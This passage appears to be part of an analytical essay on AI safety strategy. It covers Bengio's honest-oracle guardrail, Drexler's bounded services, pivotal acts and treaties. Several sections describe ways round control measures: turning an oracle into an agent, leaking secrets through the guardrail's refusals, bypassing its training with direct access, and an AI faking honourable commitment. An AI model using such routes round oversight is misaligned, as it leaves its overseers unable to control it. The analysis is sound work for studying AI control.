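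Bengio answered in the 80,000 Hours interview that an honest predictor can learn about actions without acting, from records of what any agent did and what followed. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a year or two earlier, very knowledgeable models had struggled to navigate a web page, and that developers had to train them much more to make them useful in practice. This suggests that the scaffold is the easy part of turning an oracle into an agent. The oracle must also be good at predicting what happens when someone clicks a particular button.

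### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people can have nearly all the benefits of advanced AI without a general agent. He started from how companies develop and sell AI. They build systems that perform tasks, such as translation, and a translation service could become far better than any human translator without making plans for the world.

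Developing new AI systems also consists of tasks that AI can perform. A collection of services could therefore improve AI technology quickly, including by producing new services on request, without any single system improving itself. Drexler wrote in the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a talk he gave the same year, that "automated service development is general intelligence". In his framework, agents are one kind of product, and progress doesn't depend on them.

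Drexler also disputed the economic argument. He argued that people can guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fastest steps, so oversight need not slow it down. They can also keep strategic decisions, because competition gives them little incentive to hand them over. Speed helps most with small decisions, while a company choosing its aims for the next five years can take a week to decide. An oracle suits this arrangement well, since it can list options with their costs, benefits and risks and leave the choice to its client.

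The report acknowledges that such services would bring their own dangers. They could help people build dangerous agents, and competition could favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

Drexler's picture fits part of the present market fairly well. Customers mostly give agents a particular task and expect them to stop when it is done. But an agent given a limited task can still act beyond it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

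### How far the move to agents has gone

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had presented his predictor mainly as a safe oracle, and accepted that the world is demanding and building agents. Events in 2026 support that view. OpenAI's July experiment involved tens of thousands of agents, and Claude reportedly took the lead on 26% of AI development tasks.

Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem gives an idea of how much time it would take to have a person approve each step of an agent's work. Its agents proved a theorem every 31 seconds on average. A mathematician who spent five minutes approving each of the 30,300 theorems would need more than 300 eight-hour days. Nobody had to do this, because a computer could check every proof.

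People can also make the result worse. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, the models alone did far better than people using them. Some of the loss came from users leaving out symptoms, which an agent would also have to find out somehow.

If the machine's part of each decision takes time $m$ and a person's approval takes time $h$, approving every decision multiplies the length of the job by

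$$1 + \frac{h}{m}$$

For the database program, $m$ is one second when the oracle answers each step's questions together. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each action, the job takes 31 times as long, about 1 hour and 43 minutes instead of 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Approving 20 actions at a time would cut this to 8 minutes and 20 seconds if the person could judge each batch in 30 seconds. That seems optimistic, and a person who approves batches without understanding them provides little protection.

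### When delay matters

In January 2003, a program called the Slammer worm spread across the internet by copying itself between database servers. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

If an attack spread at that initial rate through a company's 10,000 computers, a defence that reacted after 5 seconds would face one or two infected machines. After 30 seconds it would face about 12, and after 1 minute and 53 seconds all 10,000, although a real worm slows down as it runs out of targets. An analyst who read the oracle's warning and thought for two minutes before approving a response would be too late to save any of the computers.

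The company can solve this without a general agent. Its staff can decide in advance that code will disconnect any computer the oracle rates at least 90% likely to be infected. The code can take only one kind of action, which people can reverse, and it doesn't search for plans. If the oracle is calibrated on these cases, no more than about one in ten of the disconnected machines will be healthy. The main danger is that an attacker learns the rule and makes healthy machines look infected. In a hospital, disconnecting those machines could do more harm than the worm, so staff would have to exempt some machines and protect them another way.

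If a laboratory's board spends three days questioning the oracle before deciding whether to start a 90-day training run, $h/m$ is 3/90 and the project takes about 3% longer. An agent that started the run at once would save those three days but remove the best opportunity to stop it. Decisions to train or release a powerful model are mostly like this. They are few, slow to carry out and hard to reverse, so people can keep making them with little delay.

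Many jobs fall between these cases. A programming agent makes hundreds of small choices an hour, most of them harmless. The company would lose a lot by approving each one, but it may not know in advance which few matter. The demand for agents is hardest to resist in jobs like this, and Bengio's longer-term plan addresses them.

### Bengio's plan for an honest agent

Once the guardrail is in use, Bengio wants LawZero to build an agent from the honest predictor. In its simplest form, the agent uses the predictor to estimate the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and chooses actions for which that probability is high.

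An agent that ranks actions by multiplying the chance of achieving the user's goal by the chance of being safe can still choose a risky one. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of achieving the goal and a 95% chance of being safe, while another has chances of 60% and 99.9%. If the two outcomes are independent, the first action scores about 86% and the second about 60%, so the agent would choose the first and accept a 5% risk of harm. It still needs the guardrail to reject actions above a fixed level of risk.

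Wiblin objected that turning the oracle into an agent this way might be too easy, and asked whether the result would still be safe. Bengio agreed that it might not be if developers trained the agent and the guardrail separately, and he called the fully adversarial case hopeless.

His solution is to train the part that chooses actions and the guardrail together, as one neural network that answers two kinds of question. Developers can then prevent training from pushing the choice of actions into areas where the guardrail is uncertain. Bengio says the resulting agent would have the same kind of mathematical guarantee as the predictor, with a vanishingly small chance of achieving any harmful goal too difficult for a randomly initialised network to achieve by luck. The July 2026 paper proves its bound only for the predictor.

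Joint training is a sensible response to the search for errors, but it protects only those who use it. Someone with access to the finished predictor could still write the five-step program or train a separate agent against it. Bengio acknowledges that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

He expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models of the same size, since only the training objective and the preparation of the data would change. The stages of the plan differ greatly in price:

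| Version | What it needs | Does the theory's guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail made by retraining an existing model | Much less than training a new model | No |
| Small predictor trained from scratch, with under 10 billion adjustable weights | What academic groups can already train | In principle, but the model would be too weak to compete |
| Full-size predictor trained from scratch | Billions of dollars | Yes, if training meets the conditions |
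| Honest agent | Computing power similar to that of the best current models, and probably years of work | Bengio says it will |

At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to get hundreds of millions from governments. That would pay for a demonstration but not for a full-size model.

Wiblin estimated that using a full-size honest model as a monitor would roughly double the computing cost, since a company would have to train two models. Bengio agreed, although he thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller. He added that a small monitor may be too weak to catch a capable agent, while a full-size one of the usual kind also doubles the cost without being trustworthy. The extra cost of an honest monitor would therefore be smaller for a company that already pays for a full-size one.

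### Why companies might not wait

According to Bengio, companies take excessive risks because of competition. A company that held back a dangerous model would drop out of the race and become irrelevant, and governments avoid regulation for fear of helping other countries. An AI that was both safe and competitive would change companies' incentives, because they would benefit commercially from using it.

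Bengio even expects the honest system to be more capable, since it would reason in explicit steps and look for causes that still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true he would expect the leading companies to be investing more in the approach. Bengio replied that they didn't really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He thought they had the money to pursue it but were too busy with small improvements to their current methods. He has since published the theory of the predictor, so companies can now judge it, but only experiments can show whether such a system would match their agents.

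Wiblin suggested that a company losing under the current approach might be more willing to gamble on a different one. Bengio found this plausible but was more interested in a coalition of governments. He also thinks early versions could sell in fields such as banking, where an unreliable agent can do a lot of damage and customers might accept somewhat lower performance.

Wiblin also objected that if patching current systems could reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would be worth four times as much as an ideal design that removed the remaining 10%. Bengio answered that one kind of work doesn't rule out the other, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. This is reasonable if money is the limit, but less convincing if the limit is the attention of a few hundred researchers who could do either.

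### What would let an oracle stay an oracle

An owner has the least reason to turn an oracle into an agent where the oracle does about as well as an agent would. Matching an agent is already realistic for large, slow decisions, and a few fixed responses written in advance can cover many emergencies. It is much less realistic for programming and other work made up of thousands of small steps.

Governments could require a person to approve particular actions, such as large payments, changes to a power grid or the start of a big training run. Bengio thinks regulation would be easier to pass once someone had demonstrated a safe and competitive AI, because a government could then demand evidence of safety without giving up the economic benefits. Such regulation would favour his honest agent at least as much as an oracle. A blanket ban on agents would be hard to enforce, because the five-step program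 can run on a customer's own computer and the oracle receives only a series of questions from it.

An agreement among developers has the same weakness. Inspectors have some chance of finding a secret training run, because it takes months and many chips. But a developer that already has an oracle could turn it into an agent in an afternoon. The agreement would therefore have to cover access to the oracle, for example by keeping it in a jointly supervised building and limiting it to 1,000 questions a day. At that rate, the 10,000 questions for moving the database would take ten days, while a safety team with 40 careful questions would barely be affected.

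Even then, a developer could use the questions to extract the code of a separate agent. At one bit per answer, a 10-kilobyte program would take 80 days, and the agent would not need the oracle once it was running. So the supervisors would have to read the questions as well as count them.

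## Whether an oracle could support a pivotal act

Supervisors who read every question put to an oracle can't stop a developer elsewhere from building a dangerous AI without it. Yudkowsky therefore judges safety proposals by whether they could support a pivotal act. A pivotal act is an action that by itself removes most of the danger from unsafe AI, for example by preventing anyone from building it.

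### Why Yudkowsky sets this test

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't make the world safe just by being careful, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop any of them from destroying the world.

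Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody releases an AI that causes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one such catastrophe over 50 years is 99.5%. An oracle that helped people halve the yearly chance would only lower the 50-year chance to 92%. A pivotal act has to bring the yearly chance close to zero and keep it there until people know how to build advanced AI safely.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend it. He chose it because he thinks it requires slightly more power than a pivotal act needs, and he expects all the known candidates to remain too extreme for public debate. He also argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a task that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do. His standard of safety is low, though,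 since he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

LessWrong's page on pivotal acts defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that doesn't. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The page keeps the definition strict because researchers are tempted to call their own work pivotal whenever it might help a little. Under this strict definition, the theorem-proving box is not pivotal.

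One of the page's examples that qualifies as a pivotal act is an AI building a device that copies 50 researchers' brains into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers could then do a century's work in less than four days. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be short of time. The oracle in the 100-day project made research about nine times faster at best, which is useful but far less than 10,000 times.

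### What an oracle gives up

Arbital's dialogue between Alice and Bob is mainly about this loss of power. An AI that can act might protect people from other AIs, at least for a while, whereas with an oracle people would have to protect themselves. Bob says that if an oracle is only 0.01% safer than a genie, the extra safety isn't worth the lost power.

A system's chance of success is $s \times w$, where $s$ is the chance that it is safe and $w$ is the chance that, if safe, it is enough to end the danger. In an invented example, a genie has $s$ = 20% and $w$ = 90%, so its chance of success is 18%. An oracle with $s$ = 60% and $w$ = 10% is three times as likely to be safe, but its chance of success is only 6%. Even if the oracle were certain to be safe, its chance of success would rise only to 10%.

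This comparison leaves out what happens after a failure. An unsafe genie may kill everyone, but if a safe oracle proves insufficient, people can still try something else.

An owner can recover the lost power by asking the oracle to write the code for a genie. Bob replies that such an oracle is as useful as a genie but no easier to build safely. Alice then suggests asking only for a few bits, enough to identify which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger. Bob objects that a hostile AI could use even that answer to steer the future towards another hostile AI. An honest oracle would not do this, so Alice's question would be useful again, provided that at least one of the policies would work.

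### Three ways to use the answers

Arbital's advice is to say exactly how a restricted AI would save the world, because the details often show that a plan is either unsafe or useless. Here are three candidates, with rough guesses for the times:

| | Design for a safe agent | Technology that blocks other AIs | Plan for a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the oracle supplies | A training method, and the chance that the agent will obey | Designs for secure computers, detectors and shutdown devices | Terms that governments would accept, and ways to catch cheating |
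| What people must do | Choose the agent's task, train it and release it | Build the equipment and install it in every country | Negotiate, ratify, inspect and punish |
| Time | Months | Years | Years to agree, then decades of enforcement |
| Where it fails | The oracle knows no reliable method | A country refuses, or the detector makes mistakes | A country withdraws, or dangerous AI becomes cheap enough to hide |

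Yudkowsky's own estimates make the safe agent look surprisingly practical. His *AGI Ruin* claims that if people had a textbook from 100 years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But in a discussion with Shah in late 2021, he said that an AI smart enough to provide this textbook would be unsafe and would kill its users. An honest oracle wouldn't hide a trap in the book, so the main question is whether it knows what the book should contain. A 1,000-page book contains about 24 million bits, which would take nine months to extract at one yes/no question a second. Building the agent would take another six months, and the total of 15 months is less than the two years before the other five developers catch up.

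The oracle's knowledge may also be incomplete. Suppose it estimates that the agent has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that another year of research would reduce this to 4%. If rivals have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during that year, the total risk of waiting is 13.6%, so releasing the agent now is safer. If the rivals' risk is 5%, the total risk of waiting is 8.8%, so waiting is safer. Either way, the people who decide are taking a large risk on behalf of everyone else.

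The second candidate is the "AI immune system" that the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. In it, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices sends out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. An oracle could help design every part, but people would still have to persuade or force every country to accept the system. In the comments, Yudkowsky asks who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

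The detector would also have to be extremely accurate. If it checks 100 million computers a day and wrongly flags one in 100 million, it destroys about one computer a day by mistake, and some of those will belong to foreign armies. Another commenter points out that software complex enough to recognise unfamiliar AIs is probably complex enough for an AI to hack.

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, now pursues the third candidate, an international halt to smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023, partly to make such a halt more likely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an example treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. It mainly limits the scale of AI training and restricts certain research.

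MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a treaty that controlled only chips would not last, because better algorithms could let people build superintelligence with far less computing power. For example, if the computing power needed for a dangerous system halves every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they could miss 100 chips in a large room. MIRI therefore also proposes restricting the publication of such algorithms and steering key researchers towards safer work.

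When someone proposes a modest use of AI, Yudkowsky often asks why people don't start on the work now without AI. People have already started on the treaty without it. An oracle could still help a great deal by designing inspections and giving governments evidence they can check, but the treaty would depend more on the governments than on the oracle.

### Whether powerful plans are dangerous in anyone's hands

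Some people hope that a plan will be safe if the AI only writes it and people carry it out. The researcher Richard Ngo suggested such an AI in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. Shah and Yudkowsky record that Yudkowsky did not consider it a significant improvement. He argued that plans powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous in human hands too, and that an AI whose plans were too weak to have any large effect would be useless.

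An oracle that simply reports the plan most likely to work will probably report a harmful one, even if it has no goals of its own. If all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring a lot of money, computers and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of acquiring them would hurt people. A plan needs many extra details to respect everything that people care about, and including them would not raise its rank.

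The plan may also include a new AI agent. If a research project has 50 experiments with two possible results each, a plan that covers every sequence of results needs about $10^{15}$ branches. A shorter plan has to leave the later decisions to someone or something that can think, and a powerful agent is an obvious choice. People with an oracle can instead run one experiment at a time, report each result and ask what to do next, which takes only 50 rounds of questions.

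Critics of the argument replace "cure cancer" with other goals, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but it is clearly wrong about chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters without seizing any resources, and it seems right about the galaxy. Something besides the structure must therefore determine which goals are dangerous. When critics made this reply, the Riemann hypothesis was unproved, so they could only guess that the argument failed there too. Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Claude, and Claude did not take over anything in the process.

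Defenders of the argument can answer that chess and number theory are isolated from the world. A programmer can define the goal exactly, and nobody's life depends on how the program reaches it. A pivotal act has to deal with billions of people and with developers who don't want to stop. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that every AI able to plan such an act would be dangerous. People took over the planet long before they could do advanced mathematics. An AI might instead be far better at science than at gaining power.

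Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful plans require forecasting consequences and getting around obstacles. But he was more optimistic about an AI that only states plans, because such a plan could accidentally cause extinction only if it were too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise what it would do. Shah thought there was a reasonable chance that this would keep people safe until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought it was contradictory to ask for a system that is weak enough to be safe but can still do a world-saving task, and compared it to asking for water that isn't wet.

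### What an honest description of a plan changes

People can ask an honest oracle what a plan would cause, so they don't have to foresee the consequences themselves. Suppose a laboratory wants to prevent unsafe AI for 50 years, and the oracle's first plan is to sabotage every chip factory. If the staff ask about side effects, the oracle might answer that hospitals will run short of equipment and that there is an 8% chance of war.

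The laboratory can also include safety in the original request by asking for a plan with less than a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Harmless plans may be extremely rare. If only one working plan in ten billion is harmless, people who take ten hours to judge each plan would need about 11 million years to judge ten billion. The yes/no method takes one question per bit of the plan, however rare good plans are, as long as the oracle can judge plans.

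Finding such a plan would not refute Yudkowsky's claim about pivotal weak acts, because that claim concerns AI that is safe because it is weak, and a capable honest oracle is safe to question because of how it was built. If the oracle couldn't find such a plan, the laboratory could ask how risky the safest plan it had found was. An answer of 8% would be a strong reason to look for an alternative to a pivotal act.

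So honesty greatly weakens the argument that people will carry out a disastrous plan without knowing it. It helps less when the oracle can't predict a plan's effects decades ahead or when people approve a bad plan despite true answers, and it doesn't help at all if people want the harm. Ngo himself rejected the idea that human control would prevent destruction, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use AI for things that could destroy the world.

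### Letting people plan while the oracle solves problems

*An AI-in-a-box success model* proposes that people make the long-term plan and ask a boxed oracle only technical questions whose answers they can test quickly. It considers two kinds of oracle, neither fully honest. One cares only about its reward for the current question. The other wants its operators to stay in power because it strongly prefers that no other AI take over.

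Its example plan has three steps, and the author calls it stupid and offers it only as an illustration:

1. Earn $100 billion by asking the oracle for a program that predicts share prices.
2. Find out what every advanced AI researcher is doing, with an intelligence agency that has ten times the budget of America's National Security Agency, and with unknown software flaws that the oracle finds.
3. Bribe the researchers to stop.

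The author, a former high-frequency trader, is right that people could test the first answer quickly. If 550 of 1,000 independent trades make a profit, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is less than one in 1,000, assuming even odds on each trade. But the $100 billion would fund an agency ten times the size of the National Security Agency for only one year, since the author puts the NSA's budget at $10 billion a year. The author also admits that the third step wouldn't work as described and leaves open how to make the researchers stop.

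An honest oracle would improve this plan because the operators could also ask it about long-term strategy, without the elaborate precautions against manipulation. They might learn early on that bribery has a 2% chance of success. But a private company would still be spying on researchers all over the world, and the oracle would help with that as readily as with anything else.

### An AI that promises to act

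*Honorable AI* proposes that the AI itself perform the pivotal act. People would find or make an AI of about human intelligence that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. They would offer it half the universe in return for destroying all attempts to build advanced AI for 1,000 years while disturbing human life as little as possible. If it agreed, they would release it and let it become more capable.

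The plan relies on the AI never lying and being able to bind itself to a future action. The AI therefore can't say yes unless it has committed itself. If it prefers the deal to no deal, it will make the commitment and then truthfully say yes.

This takes much more than an oracle's honesty, because the AI would have to keep its word through what might feel like a million years of learning and change. The author gives three reasons to doubt that it would. Someone honourable in ordinary life may not be honourable towards strange aliens, and people would be strange aliens to this AI. The AI could also lose its commitment by accident while improving itself. And if an AI works out that people are looking for honourable AIs, it has a reason to pretend to be one.

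Finding the right AI would be hard even if no candidate pretended to be honourable. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is honourable, and a test passes 90% of the honourable ones and 1% of the others. Then only about 8% of those that pass are honourable. For that share to reach 90%, the test would have to pass no more than one in 10,000 of the others. An honest oracle could help by estimating whether a candidate would keep its promise, though it would have little evidence about how any mind behaves after such a long time. The author thinks a long ban on advanced AI, enforced by people, would be better than this plan.

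### Critch's case against pivotal acts

Critch agrees that one safe AI project won't protect the world if unsafe projects continue. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he rejects the conclusion that the first developer of safe AI should use it to shut down the others by force. A developer could instead show its new capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could help regulate AI.

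He also argues that merely planning a pivotal act does damage. Other institutions won't trust a laboratory that plans to destroy their computers, and rival developers will race harder because they are afraid of it. The laboratory has to hire people willing to attack others, and these employees may come to distrust each other. Once they have a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

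Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy the hardware of an out-of-control AI in an emergency, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build them. He would prefer several countries and companies to build different parts of something like the AI immune system, one piece at a time, because that would alarm people less than one laboratory secretly preparing to change the world.

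Yudkowsky replies that Critch's alternative sounds less frightening only because it is vague. A commenter on Critch's first post makes the related point that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People mostly favour pivotal acts because they don't expect to convince institutions such as the United Nations. An honest oracle makes Critch's approach more realistic, because it can produce demonstrations that outsiders can check. It can also name the official whose support matters most and predict what would persuade them.

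Many small gains can also add up to a large one. In the card game, going from 10% red aces to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. No single improvement that multiplies the odds by 1.1 would count as pivotal, but 47 of them would have the same effect. An oracle that helps with security one month and inspections the next could contribute many such gains. But 47 successes in a row is a lot to hope for, and the gains would have to be real, independent and fast enough.

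### Weapons and lasting power

A technology that can shut down every other AI gives its owner enormous power. An honest oracle will help anyone become that owner, just as it will tell a terrorist how to make a virus more contagious or a president how to avoid ever losing an election.

Dictators might benefit from an honest oracle more than most people would, because they often get bad information from subordinates who are afraid to tell them the truth. The oracle would tell a dictator which generals are likely to rebel, which lies the public has stopped believing, and which protests will grow if the police ignore them.

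Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to take lasting control of the world is "probably even more likely" than people losing control of AI. One reason is that he now sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control, but his guarantees don't cover misuse. He expects AI to help rulers watch their opponents, shape public opinion and develop new weapons, making such a regime harder to remove than twentieth-century dictatorships.

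The simplest treaty he proposes has three terms. Countries that develop advanced AI must do so safely. They must not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. And they must share the benefits, because he thinks the world would be unstable otherwise.

Wiblin objected that 20 governments could jointly oppress the rest of the world, or that their leaders could use AI against their own people. A company, by contrast, doesn't have an army yet. Bengio answered that the members would need a clear agreement on their mission, and that a group of ten governments is more likely to withstand one bad member than a single government is to withstand its own corruption. This seems right, but the argument is weakest in the case Wiblin described, where all the members gain by breaking the rules together.

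### Withholding dangerous answers

An oracle can refuse a question without lying. For example, Bengio's guardrail would block a question about how to build a bomb. He says society should decide how much risk is acceptable for each kind of harm.

However, it is hard to make an oracle both honest and able to keep secrets. *A tension between two prosaic alignment subgoals* points out that a method for getting a model to report what it believes could also extract dangerous knowledge, even if developers have perfectly trained the model never to reveal it. A solution to ELK would therefore be useful to both safety researchers and weapon makers. Anyone with full access to the oracle could question the predictor directly and bypass the training that keeps the oracle from revealing this knowledge.

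Refusals can also reveal secrets. Suppose someone goes through 1,000 chemicals and asks whether each one is a nerve agent. If the guardrail lets every "no" through and blocks every "yes", the blocked questions are a list of nerve agents. To prevent this, the guardrail has to refuse all 1,000 questions, including the ones with harmless answers. A doctor who needs to know whether a patient was exposed to a nerve agent then gets no answer either.

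The owner could give the doctor special access, but someone has to decide who else gets it. One commenter on the post would give everyone a personal superintelligence that does whatever its owner wants. Another answers that most people don't want a single rogue to be able to destroy everything. Suppose eight billion people had an unrestricted oracle. If one in a million wanted to commit mass murder, 8,000 people would. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the world could expect eight successful attacks a year.

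Restricting the oracle to a few trusted people would prevent most of those attacks, but it would give those people the advantage that Bengio fears. A coalition of ten governments could share control of the guardrail and require seven votes to change what it allows, so that one corrupt government couldn't unlock a weapon design alone. But four governments could then block an urgent change, even if the oracle had honestly told all ten that delay would be a disaster.
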